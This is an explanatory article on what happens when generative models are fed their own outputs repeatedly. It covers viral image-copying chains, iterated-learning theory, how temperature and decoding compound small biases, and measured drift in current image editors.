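# Feeding a generative model its own outputs: how small biases grow and when the loop settles

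## What does it mean to feed a generative model its own outputs?

A generative model is a program that has learned from examples to produce new text, images or sound, and a user can give its output back to it as the next input. In late March 2025, a user of the social network X gave ChatGPT a photograph of a friend with the instruction "create the exact replica of this image, don't change a thing", then submitted each new copy in turn, 74 times in all. The user described an early copy as synthetic-looking and "a bit off". By the end, according to Know Your Meme's *Replicate This Image 100 Times* (2025), the pale, curly-haired friend in the image had become a dark-skinned woman resting her head on her hands.

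In a *self-sampling loop*, a generative model's output becomes its next input, while the model itself stays the same. The puzzle is how a tendency too small to matter in one output can dominate the result after many, and where the process ends.

Image generators do not duplicate the pixels of a picture they are given. According to *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026), a guide to one of Google's image generators, the model reinterprets the picture, and each reinterpretation adds small errors. When a commenter on Language Log's *Replicate evolve the image…* (2025) objected that anyone who wants an exact copy can duplicate the file, the linguist Mark Liberman replied that the point, aside from amusement, is to learn something about how these programs make images.

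### One pass through the model

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, it computes a probability for each possible token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. Image generators usually involve chance too, often because they start from random noise.

*Temperature* controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. The model first gives each token a raw score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 the word "big" has a 60% chance and "large" has 40%. At temperature 2 the chances become about 55% and 45%, at 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and at 0.1 they become 98% and 2%. At zero the software always takes the most likely token. Pozo Ramos notes in *temperature*, a glossary entry from October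 2026, that some current reasoning models reject any value but the default. Anyone running a loop on one of those models can't use temperature to adjust its randomness.

Even at temperature zero, the same input often produces different outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to how busy the server is. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can determine which one is chosen. In a single answer this only swaps one word for a synonym, but in a loop the synonym becomes part of the next input, and two runs with identical starts can diverge from there.

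### What the loop repeats

Write x(0) for the starting text or picture and x(n) for the result after n passes. Then

x(n+1) = F(x(n)).

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for chains of rewritten texts, and *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) uses it for pictures and sound.

F includes the instruction, the sampling and the file handling as well as the model. The instruction usually stays the same from pass to pass, but its wording matters. Perez and colleagues found that texts moved more strongly towards a common end under open-ended instructions than under tightly constrained ones. Sampling makes the output of F a random draw rather than one fixed answer. File handling covers whatever the software does to the file before or after the model works on it. For example, according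 to *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image*, Gemini 3 Pro Image compresses pictures approaching 7 megabytes before the model works on them. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked an image model for exact replicas a hundred times over. Some of their starting pictures were more than 5,000 pixels wide, but they made most copies at the service's default "2K" resolution, so the first pass had to lose detail however good the model was. A blur that builds up over fifty copies may therefore come partly from file handling, as well as from anything the model learned.

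### Four kinds of loop

In *repeated copying or rewriting*, the model gets back only its latest output. Tang and colleagues ensured this by running each step in a separate chat session, so the model received only the last picture.

*Two alternating models* also form a loop. CycleGAN is a pair of image translators, one turning horses into zebras and the other zebras into horses. Vats and colleagues passed pictures back and forth between them for 200 rounds. If H is one translator and G the other, a full round is x(n+1) = G(H(x(n))), which we can treat as a single function F. Pairing a program that draws from captions with one that captions drawings gives the same structure. The format changes at every half-step, and whatever the caption leaves out never reaches the next picture.

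A *conversation* feeds back its whole history. When two copies of one chatbot answer each other, which is called self-play, each reply depends on the full transcript so far. The formula still holds if x(n) stands for the transcript, which grows with every message. The opening message stays in the transcript but becomes a smaller share of it, one part in a hundred after a hundred messages of equal length. The amount of input to process also grows, which is why Tang and colleagues avoided feeding back the whole history. Making a hundred copies within one session would have the model take in 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pictures instead of 100. Language models run a small loop of this kind inside every answer, because each new token joins the text from which the model computes the next one.

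In a *retraining loop*, a model's outputs become training data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes this loop as a series of generations, in which each model produces the data used to train the next.

Of the four, only retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Copying, alternation and conversation change only the input, so starting a new session from a fresh photograph removes the damage. After retraining, the damage is in the weights and affects people who had no part in the loop. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy *model collapse*.

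Outputs can still degrade even if the model doesn't change. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, point out that their loop with GPT-4 avoids model collapse because it involves no training. But Vats and colleagues found degradation in a frozen model. They trained an image generator once on handwritten digits, froze it, and for 250 rounds conditioned it on features extracted from its own latest pictures. The pictures gradually lost fine detail, although the digits stayed recognisable for many rounds.

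### Words for where a loop goes

*Per-step bias* is the average change that one pass makes in some property, such as brightness, politeness or length. A clock that gains two seconds a day has a per-step bias of two seconds. *Drift* is the accumulated change from the start, so after thirty days the clock has drifted by a minute. The clock's bias is constant, but a loop's bias can depend on its current output, and it may shrink to zero or change sign as the loop runs. Vats and colleagues therefore track two distances for each generation of pictures, one from the previous generation and one from the originals, and they treat the loop as settled when both distances level off.

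A *fixed point* is a state that one more pass leaves unchanged. If you type 100 into a calculator and keep pressing the square-root key, the display shows 10, then about 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, and eventually settles at 1. Zero is also a fixed point, since its square root is zero, but no other starting number leads to it. The number 1 is also an *attractor*, a state (or a set of states) that the loop moves towards from many starting points. In experiments, attraction varies in strength, which Perez and colleagues score from 0 to 1 according to how little the final text depends on the initial one.

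The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it. Rain falling on one side of a mountain ridge ends up in one river, and rain falling on the other side ends up in another. Each slope is a basin, and near the crest, landing a few metres away can change which river the rain reaches.

A loop with randomness in it rarely stops at a single state, but it can settle into a *stationary distribution*, a spread of outputs that stays the same after another pass even though individual outputs keep changing. For example, suppose a wet day is followed by a dry one 30% of the time, and a dry day by a wet one 10% of the time. In the long run, three quarters of days are dry, whatever the weather was on the first day, but tomorrow's weather is still uncertain. *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (2017) writes the condition for a stationary distribution as sQ = s, where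 s is the distribution and Q is the table of probabilities of moving between states.

The process can stop depending on its starting point in this way only if chance can eventually move it from any state to any other. The horse and zebra loop had no randomness, and the textures and stripe patterns it ended with depended on the starting picture.

### Return to the typical, and caricature

A loop can settle with or without exaggerating anything. In a *return to the typical*, drift ends at outputs the model commonly produces anyway, while in *caricature*, it ends with some feature exaggerated beyond what the model produces in a single pass.

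Zhu and Griffiths built a loop to reveal GPT-4's background expectations. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan, then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each. In theory, if a guesser combines its background expectations with the evidence according to Bayes' rule and samples its guess from the result, the chain's stationary distribution is the background expectation. They estimated that the lifespan chains took about two rounds to reach this distribution. The method assumes that GPT-4's guessing is close enough to Bayesian inference. Perez and colleagues prefer not to assume that language models have such expectations, and instead look for the point where the texts stop changing.

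Something similar happens when a model edits an image repeatedly. *Agent Banana* (2026) reports that over several rounds, the parts of a picture that nobody asked to change drift towards the textures and style the generator tends to produce, even though every round looks realistic.

The best-known proposed example of caricature comes from Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. It suggests that Anthropic's chatbot Claude has a barely perceptible bias towards talk of consciousness and bliss, which grows until it dominates when two copies converse. The essay calls this "just a theory". Simulated language learners provide firmer evidence of amplification. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), small neural networks learned quantifiers (words like "all" or "many") over 300 generations of ten networks, with each generation learning from the one before. A single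 learner has a mild bias towards monotone quantifiers. "At least three" is monotone, unlike "exactly three", because adding more cases can never make it false. Over the generations, the measured degree of monotonicity rose to nearly 1, its maximum, under many different settings. The networks were newly trained in each generation, so the result applies directly to retraining loops but only by analogy to a chatbot whose weights stay fixed.

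A loop can end at an extreme without caricature. Zhu and Griffiths also showed GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips, asked it how often the coin would land heads, and used its answer to generate the next ten flips. The chains started from 30, 50 or 70% heads, and most ended close to 0 or 100%. On the Bayesian reading, GPT-4 assumed from the start that such a coin would strongly favor one side, and the loop revealed that assumption. To tell whether a loop has exaggerated its inputs or revealed an existing assumption, one needs a baseline of what the model produces when it has no earlier output to work from.

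The difference affects how to test a loop. If the loop only returns to the typical, a few hundred ordinary outputs will show roughly where it is heading, and the endpoint will be no stranger than what users already get. If it caricatures, testing outputs one at a time will not reveal the endpoint, so testers have to run the loop. Perez and colleagues found that texts late in a chain often had significantly different properties from texts after one pass. That is good evidence against relying on single-pass tests, but it does not show which of the two outcomes occurred, since a slow return to the typical would give the same result.

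### Two forerunners

Loops of this kind are older than generative models. In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a method he called serial reproduction. One person studied a story or a drawing and reproduced it from memory, then the next person did the same with that reproduction, and so on. Perez and colleagues took the design of their chains from this tradition. Bartlett found that detail disappeared and that what people already knew shaped what survived. He also had individual readers recall a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", repeatedly at lengthening intervals. His English participants dropped what was foreign to them or made it familiar, so that canoes turned into boats. Their versions returned to what was typical in their Edwardian upbringing, much as the outputs of a generative loop return to what is typical for the model.

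The composer Alvin Lucier's *I Am Sitting in a Room* (1969) comes closer to caricature. Lucier recorded a short spoken text, played the tape back into the room, recorded that, and repeated the process. Every room returns some frequencies more strongly than others. The effect is slight in one playback but compounds, so a frequency that comes back 5% stronger than its neighbour each time is nearly five times as strong after 32 playbacks. In the version that DRAM Online's *Alvin Lucier* describes, the listener hears the text 32 times over some 40 minutes, and by the end only the rhythm of the words survives, carried by ringing tones. MoMA's *Collecting Alvin Lucier’s I Am Sitting in a Room* (2015) calls those tones entirely specific to the space. Nicolas Collins, in the notes on DRAM Online, describes them more exactly as the resonances that the room and the voice have in common, since a room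 cannot build up a frequency the voice never supplied. The comparison with generative models is limited because a room only strengthens or weakens what is already on the tape, whereas an image model can add things that were never in the photograph.

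## How can a bias too small to notice dominate after many rounds?

A generative model can strengthen or weaken what is already in its input, as Lucier's room did, and it can also add the same small amount on every pass. The simplest formula with both effects is

x(n+1) = r·x(n) + b.

Let x be the yellow tint that a copied picture has gained over the original. Each pass keeps a fraction r of the existing tint and adds b. Suppose b = 0.05 and people first notice the tint when x reaches 1. The first copy has a twentieth of that, so nobody notices it. How much the tint grows over later passes depends on r.

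| r | After 1 round | After 10 | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.99 | settles at 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 3.2 | settles at 5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5 | keeps rising steadily |
| 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 30 | rises faster and faster |

After ten rounds, none of the four tints is visible. By round 100, one is at the threshold of visibility and another is at thirty times that threshold.

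The tint stops changing when a pass removes as much as it adds. With r = 0.95, each pass removes 5% of the tint, which at x = 1 equals the 0.05 added. With r = 0.99, a pass removes only 1%, so the tint has to reach 5 before the two amounts match. For any r below 1, the limit is b/(1 − r). Perez and colleagues estimate such limits for real chains of rewritten text. At r = 1, a pass removes none of the tint, so it keeps growing by the same amount each round. At r = 1.03, each pass also strengthens the existing tint by 3%, which would bring it to more than 600 after 200 rounds. A real picture can't get that far because a pixel has a maximum brightness, so the formula describes only the growth before that maximum is reached.

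Copying the original once shows b but not r. A tester could estimate r without running a long loop by giving the model a picture that is already very yellow. From x = 10, one pass leads to 9.55, 9.95, 10.05 or 10.35, depending on r. Those changes are also too small to see, so the tester would have to average over many copies. The estimate is only useful if r stays the same from x = 0 to x = 10.

### Features that come and go

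Unlike a tint, which varies by degrees, glasses are either present on a face or absent. Suppose each round adds glasses to 2% of bare faces and removes them from 0.5% of faces that have them. Among many loops that start with a bare face, 2% have glasses after one round, 18% after ten and 74% after a hundred. The share levels off at 80%, because at that point equal numbers of faces gain and lose glasses. In every hundred faces, an average of 0.4 of the 20 bare ones gain glasses each round, and 0.4 of the other 80 lose them.

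Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, derive the general formula: the chance of gaining the feature divided by the sum of the chances of gaining and losing it. The end state depends only on the ratio of the two chances, so 20% and 5% would also lead to 80%, roughly ten times sooner. A single loop keeps changing, with glasses staying on for 200 rounds on average and then off for 50. But if the model never removed glasses, every loop would end up with them, however rarely the model added them. Griffiths and Kalish call a state like this, which a chain can enter but never leave, a *sink*.

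The 2% only measures how often the model departs from its input, since a copy mostly follows the original picture. The gap between 2% and 80% therefore doesn't show that the loop hugely exaggerates the bias. A better comparison for the 80% is how often the model draws glasses when it has no picture to copy. If that is also 80%, the loop has returned to what the model typically draws.

### Preferences that sharpen

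Suppose a text uses "big" 51% of the time and "large" 49%. The odds are 51/49, or about 1.04. If each round raises the odds to the power 1.1, "big" has 51.1% after one round, 52.6% after ten, 67% after 30, 86% after 40 and 99% after 50. Its share grows slowly at first because the logarithm of the odds starts near zero and increases by only a tenth of its value each round. An exactly even split would stay even, but if "big" started at 49%, it would almost disappear.

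Temperature raises odds to a power, and a power of 1.1 corresponds to a temperature of about 0.91. A low temperature doesn't compound by itself, because the software applies it afresh to whatever probabilities the model computes. The preference sharpens round after round only if the shifted proportion survives in the output and influences the next pass. This requires an output long enough to reflect a 51% preference, such as a long transcript or a training set, rather than a single word.

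If a model always chooses the more likely option, "big" goes from 51% to 100% in a single round. Astral Codex Ten suggests this as a reason early image generators drew almost only white people. If white people were the most common case in the training data, a program that always took the 51% option over the 49% one would never draw anyone else. The arithmetic is right, but image generators usually start from random noise, so they are unlikely to follow such a strict rule.

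### Chains of learners

Linguists studied this kind of amplification before generative models were common. People learn a language from others who also learned it from someone else, and researchers wanted to know whether a slight preference in each learner could explain features that all languages share. In *iterated learning*, their standard model of the process, a learner sees some data, chooses a hypothesis about what produced it, and generates new data for the next learner.

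Griffiths and Kalish assumed that the learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a *prior*, P(h), the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing data. After it sees data d, its belief in h is proportional to P(d|h)·P(h), where P(d|h) is the chance that h would produce d. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which hypothesis the learner then uses. It can *sample*, so that a hypothesis it believes at 70% is chosen 70% of the time, or *maximise*, always choosing the hypothesis it believes most.

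If the learners sample, the chain converges to the prior. To see why, suppose that one learner's hypothesis is a random draw from the prior. The data it generates then appear with exactly the probabilities that the next learner expects before seeing any. Averaged over such data, the next learner's beliefs equal the prior:

Σ P(h|d)·P(d) = P(h), summed over all possible data d.

So the prior is a stationary distribution, and every chain approaches it as long as chance can eventually lead from any hypothesis to any other. Griffiths and Kalish's intuitive explanation is that the starting data are a single piece of evidence whose influence fades, while the prior acts on every learner.

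In one worked example, two languages, A and B, apply a word to different sets of objects but agree on half of all objects. Each learner sees one object and whether the previous speaker used the word for it, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. The prior probability of A is 60%. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that a sampling learner ends up with A is about 36% for the first learner, 50% for the second and 59% for the fifth.

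The outcome is different when learners maximise. Half the time, the languages agree on the object, so the learner has only its prior to go on. A maximiser then always chooses A, even if its prior for A is only 51%. Counting mistakes, a speaker of B has a 52.5% chance of being followed by a speaker of A, while the reverse has a 2.5% chance. The formula for glasses gives 52.5/(52.5 + 2.5), or about 95% for A. The result is the same for any prior for A between 50% and 95%.

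Maximising exaggerates weak preferences when the evidence is thin, but it doesn't exaggerate every preference. If the two languages agree on only a tenth of objects, Griffiths and Kalish's formula gives A a share of about 76%, so a chain of learners with a 90% prior for A would speak it less often than the prior suggests.

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, concluded that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. A conference paper with the same title, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives an example in which a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four word classes, so there are 256 possible languages. Four of these are completely regular, with every meaning in the same class. The prior only mildly favours regularity, making any one of these four about 1.7 times as probable as a language with all its meanings in different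 classes. Together the four have 2.3% of the prior probability, and a chain of sampling learners would speak one of them 2.3% of the time. With maximising learners, the figure is 58% when each learner hears ten examples and 84% when each hears only three. Dowman and colleagues note that the result often depends on the order in which the prior ranks the languages, and not on how strongly it favours some over others.

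### Do language models behave like these learners?

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If that works like Bayesian inference, the prompt is the data, the answer is the hypothesis, and the theory should predict where a loop goes. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models* used this idea. Earlier, *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) applied iterated learning to BERT, an older language model from Google.

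Zhu and Griffiths set GPT-4's temperature to 1 so that its answers would resemble samples. They also tested whether the priors they recovered could help predict separate judgments by GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein affects a gene, and they compared its judgments with the predictions of Bayesian models that used different priors. For proteins that activate the gene, predictions using the recovered prior correlated with GPT-4's judgments at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that suppress it, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior had a larger average error, 0.27 against 0.26. So the recovered prior helps a little, but this isn't strong evidence that GPT-4 reasons by Bayes' rule.

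In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) found a different explanation for the coin-flip chains that ended near 0 or 100% heads. Suppose the model has no prior bias about coins and repeats the proportion it sees. Shown 3 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 30 in 100. The next ten flips are random, so they might include 2 heads or 5, and the model repeats that proportion. The share of heads wanders until a round gives 0 or 10 heads, after which it can never change. Every chain therefore ends at an extreme, even though the bias at each step is exactly zero. A chain that starts at 30% heads has a 30% chance of ending at all heads.

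This suggests a test. If the loop reveals a prior, chains from different starting points should end with the same distribution. If the model only repeats proportions, the endpoints will depend on the start. Cui and Yu ran the coin task at temperature 1 on six models:

- GPT-4o mini's endpoints followed its starting points, as simple repetition predicts.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku reached a spread centred on 50% heads from any start, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently leaned towards tails.
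- GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left only one sink. Gemma 2 2B did something similar in the other direction.

On the lifespan task, all the models reached similar distributions regardless of starting point. So the same model can act like a sampler on one question and give nearly the same answer each time on another. Cui and Yu didn't test GPT-4, so its coin chains could reflect either a belief about coins or just repetition.

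A loop can also use the average of the model's beliefs instead of a sample or a single best hypothesis. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) prompts a model for its average estimate of how trustworthy people are, given the results of a game, and then uses that estimate to generate the next results. A perfect Bayesian who reported averages would produce a chain with the right centre but too narrow a spread, because an average leaves out the uncertainty that sampling would show.

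In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues argue, contrary to Zhu and Griffiths's assumption, that a model in a loop in effect picks the most probable hypothesis and generates from it. They prove that a chain of such learners converges on a peak of the prior. In one experiment with 243 possible rules, models inferred which of five objects switches on a light, then generated examples for the next round. Over successive rounds, the models' probabilities concentrated almost entirely on one rule, and did so faster at lower temperatures. The researchers also deliberately biased the models from the start toward the rule that the screen is "off", by naming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the examples gave only weak evidence against that rule, it came to dominate at five of the six strengths of bias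 they tried.

Their other test was closer to ordinary writing. In each round, a model produced 20 acronyms after seeing only its previous 20. When 10 of the initial 20 were common words, 96% of the final ones were. Starting with four common words led to 94%, and starting with two led to 44%. The share of common words clearly grew, but the model could still have been returning to its typical output, if it would also choose common words about 95% of the time without any examples.

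In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had Llama 3 70B learn invented languages and pass them on, always choosing the most probable token. The languages became easier for the model to learn, but sometimes degenerated in ways that languages passed between people in similar experiments do not. This fits the theory's prediction for maximisers, but because the model always chose the most probable token, the experiment can't show how much of the degeneration was due to that rule.

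Conversations fit the theory less well, because the model keeps the whole history. In principle, a Bayesian's own guesses give it no new evidence. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a drug trial with results for 50 of 100 patients. A model can predict another patient's outcome directly, or it can first make up results for some of the others and add them to the prompt. If the model is Bayesian, the direct prediction should match the average of the predictions made from many made-up sets. In synthetic tests on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the predictions agreed over short runs but drifted over longer ones in some settings. So if a self-fed conversation drifts in the same direction on average, Bayesian updating can't be the reason.

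The models that Falck and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and theorists have continued to defend the Bayesian view. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) cites a 2025 theory by Wakayama and Suzuki in which in-context learning is provably equivalent to Bayesian inference, under assumptions that a deployed chatbot may not meet. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* more cautiously calls the match between language models and iterated learning a structural correspondence, and adds that learners that don't follow Bayes' rule show the same broad behaviour. It is therefore safest to rely on the theory only for the qualitative prediction that existing habits have more influence when evidence is limited, and grow when the model consistently chooses the most probable option, and to find the exact endpoint by measurement.

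### Where the per-step bias comes from

Some of the bias comes from the training data. *On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning* (2023) points to learned preferences in vocabulary, tone and flow. These preferences need not be offensive or wrong. For example, a model has a per-step bias if it uses "however" slightly more often than the text it is rewriting.

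Companies then tune models on ratings of their answers, and those ratings can favour the typical. A common form of this tuning rewards good ratings while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the idealised solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(original probability) × e^(rating/β),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose raters like familiar-sounding answers, so that part of the rating is a·log(original probability). The tuned probability is then proportional to the original probability raised to the power 1 + a/β. If a is a tenth of β, the power is 1.1, as in the example with "big" and "large". One round of tuning applies it once, and repeated tuning on the model's own answers can compound it.

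Ren and colleagues observed a similar effect with length. They repeatedly tuned a Llama 2 model on its own answers, with another language model judging which were more helpful. The answers kept getting longer and became much longer than those of a model tuned without the loop. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth.

Tuning a model for one trait may also give it others. An Astral Codex Ten essay proposes that when a company trains a chatbot to be friendly, open-minded and curious, the chatbot imitates the kind of person who has those qualities and takes on that person's favourite subjects too. The essay has no measurements to support this, but it shows how a bias nobody chose could appear.

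Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into tokens, adds its own bias. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, the default temperature is 0.8, which raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1.25. The software also uses nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A word in the remaining 5% can't appear, so a loop that drops it may have no way to get it back.

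The last source is lost detail. Suppose that 10% of the time, a copy is too blurred to show what colour a coat is, so the model has to supply one in the next pass. If it supplies black 60% of the time, a coat of another colour has a 6% chance of turning black in any round, and a black coat has a 4% chance of changing. In the long run, 60% of the loops have a black coat, the same percentage as when the model supplies the colour. If the model always supplies black, black coats never change and every loop ends with one. The amount of blur affects only how long the loops take to reach these percentages.

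### When a bias only seems to grow in one step

The bias a model adds at each step is hard to measure without the right comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) showed this for gender and occupation in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, which compared pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion with the captioned photographs in its training data. They generated 500 pictures for each combination of 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation, they measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the generated pictures and subtracted the same distance for the training pictures.

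Among training pictures whose captions mention an engineer, 25% show women. Only 10% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers do, so the model seems to have worsened the imbalance by 15 percentage points. Across all the occupations, the average increase was 12.57 points.

But about 60% of the training captions mention the person's gender, while the test prompts never do. Captions mention gender more often when that gender is unusual for the job. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had such a caption, compared with 30% of those showing men. When Seshadri and colleagues used only the engineer captions that don't mention gender, 10% of the training pictures showed women, the same share as in the model's pictures.

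Across all occupations, removing the captions that mention gender reduced the average increase to 8.66 points. Choosing the captions most similar to the prompts reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35. Using the training captions as prompts left very little amplification. About two thirds of the apparent effect therefore came from the mismatch in wording. The remaining third might come from the model or from subtler differences that the matching missed, such as clothing or setting.

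Despite this finding, the bias can still affect a loop. Imagine that a picture of a female engineer is described only as "an engineer", and the model generates the next picture from that description. The new picture shows a woman 10% of the time, even though the model has faithfully reproduced what its training data associates with those words. The bias enters because the description omits "female", and a loop that keeps dropping such words will keep returning to whatever the shorter description usually produces.

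### Return or exaggeration

A loop returns to the model's typical outputs if it fills gaps by sampling, or if features appear and vanish at rates that balance at the model's usual frequencies. A loop with a constant push and r below 1 also settles, but the formula doesn't show whether the limit is typical. A final tint of 5 is typical if the pictures the model makes from text prompts usually have that tint, and a caricature otherwise.

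Caricature becomes likely when each pass amplifies whatever lean is already in its input, as with r above 1 or odds raised to a power above 1. At r = 1, a steady push with nothing to counter it eventually produces caricature too. Greedy choice is a borderline case. It turns a 51% probability into 100%, but the model would also write "big" every time from a blank page under the same setting. Testing whether the loop has gone beyond ordinary outputs therefore requires a baseline made with the same decoding. Random wandering into a sink, as with the coins, can produce an extreme result without any bias, and different loops will then end at different extremes.

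*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) studied how language models change their stated opinions as they discuss a topic with each other. Apart from random variation, the opinions settled after one or two exchanges. For most models, the strongest influence was a pull towards a particular view of the topic, and that view largely matched the opinion the model gave when asked alone.

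## Why does an image copied again and again turn into a caricature?

The photographs that people copied with ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 seemed to end far from the model's usual output.

OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 March 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new system could take a picture as input and produce a changed version, so each output could become the next input in a chain. The 74-step portrait appeared on X two days later. On 26 April, the artist Gene Kogan posted a chain that began with "Distracted Boyfriend", a stock photo of a man turning to look at another woman while his girlfriend stares at him. Kogan's instruction was "Generate the same photo 5 seconds into the future". Astral Codex Ten describes the first frames as plausible continuations of the scene. Hundreds of frames later, everyone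 was a monstrous caricature of a black person and the rest of the scene had gone. The essay adds that plain copying, without the five-second instruction, leads to the same result.

The essay names Kogan as the apparent discoverer, but by Know Your Meme's dates the portrait came a month earlier. The site also describes Kogan's later figures differently from the essay, as short, brown and Asian-looking. Observers can evidently disagree about the race of a badly distorted figure, so descriptions of where these chains end are rough evidence.

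On 30 April, a Reddit user posted 101 successive copies of a photo of the actor Dwayne Johnson. TechRadar's *ChatGPT viral trend gone wrong* describes how Johnson's clothes changed, then his mouth, until nothing was recognisable. His lips turned blue along the way, and the series ended in brightly coloured abstract art.

Ten years earlier, engineers at Google had built a loop that exaggerated pictures on purpose, whereas the ChatGPT users had asked for no change. The engineers' program, DeepDream (2015), used a neural network trained to recognise objects. It measured which features the network detected in a picture, adjusted the pixels to strengthen those detections, and repeated this with the result. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird came to look more like one, so the next round detected the bird more strongly. Dogs' faces often appeared in unrelated scenes because the training photographs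 included many dogs.

### Why the copy is never exact

In most current image generators, copying has three stages. First, an *encoder* compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers. The original Stable Diffusion, for example, turned a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 colour values, into 16,384 numbers. This 48-fold reduction may lose small lettering or the weave of a fabric. Next, the *generator* makes a new compressed picture, guided by the old one and by the instruction. It usually starts from random noise, so it must rebuild even the parts that should stay the same. Finally, a *decoder* turns the new compressed picture back into pixels and supplies fine texture that the compressed version only roughly specifies.

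GPT-4o's design is less certain. OpenAI calls the model autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, each depending on the earlier ones. For *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell autoregressive decoders from diffusion decoders, which work by removing noise. The classifier put GPT-4o's pictures in the diffusion group, so the model may combine the two methods, but either way it generates every pixel anew.

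Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, tested which stage does the damage by running two open models, FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3, for ten rounds with an instruction to change nothing. In one loop, they passed the compressed picture from each round of generation to the next without decoding it. In the other, they only encoded and decoded the picture. The generator caused most of the drift in colour, tone and overall structure. Encoding and decoding added a steadier error, which mattered more for fine detail. The repeated compression, which earlier researchers had tended to blame, sometimes kept colours more stable.

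Framing can drift too. Tang and colleagues found that Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) almost always cropped the picture on the first copy, probably because it can only produce certain dimensions. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model from Alibaba, redrawing a whole scene when asked for one edit, and zooming in when the process was repeated. If each copy enlarged the picture by 1%, whatever was in the middle would double in size after 70 copies. A slow zoom like this could have helped push the background out of Kogan's chain.

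The errors also make later copies harder. Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, point out that developers train editing models on clean pictures, but in a loop the models work on their own slightly damaged outputs. Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026), in *ACEdit*, give the same explanation. They ran FLUX.2 Klein for 15 editing steps, using the instruction "keep the image as is" in ten of them. An animal's soft fur gradually turned into harsh lines, and the colours shifted strongly. Both problems shrank when they trained the model on chains of its own edits, guided by a second model that always saw the clean original. The improvement supports the explanation, since the extra training adjusted only 0.3% as many parameters as the model contains.

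### How current models hold up

Tang and colleagues ran the largest of these copying experiments. They ran the standard 100-copy chain five times on each of twelve pictures, including a skyscraper, a sand dune and a plate of potstickers. Nano Banana Pro's copies became visibly worse after about 5 to 10 steps, with grainy noise and in some cases a greenish tint. In a grid of cartoon portraits, eyes shaded in red, orange, purple and blue lost their orange and purple within five steps. Asking the model to remove noise at every step didn't help. In shorter chains of 20 copies, FLUX.2 scattered dots over objects, Nano Banana 2 added wrinkles along their outlines, and Qwen Image Edit simplified textures and duplicated objects on the other side of the picture.

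Wang and colleagues measured drift with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. Identical pictures score 0. They used 120 photographs and illustrations of creatures, buildings and scenery. After ten rounds of "no change", the average score across their six categories was about 0.46 for FLUX.2 Klein, 0.62 for ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, 0.76 for Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.0, and 0.88 for an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3.

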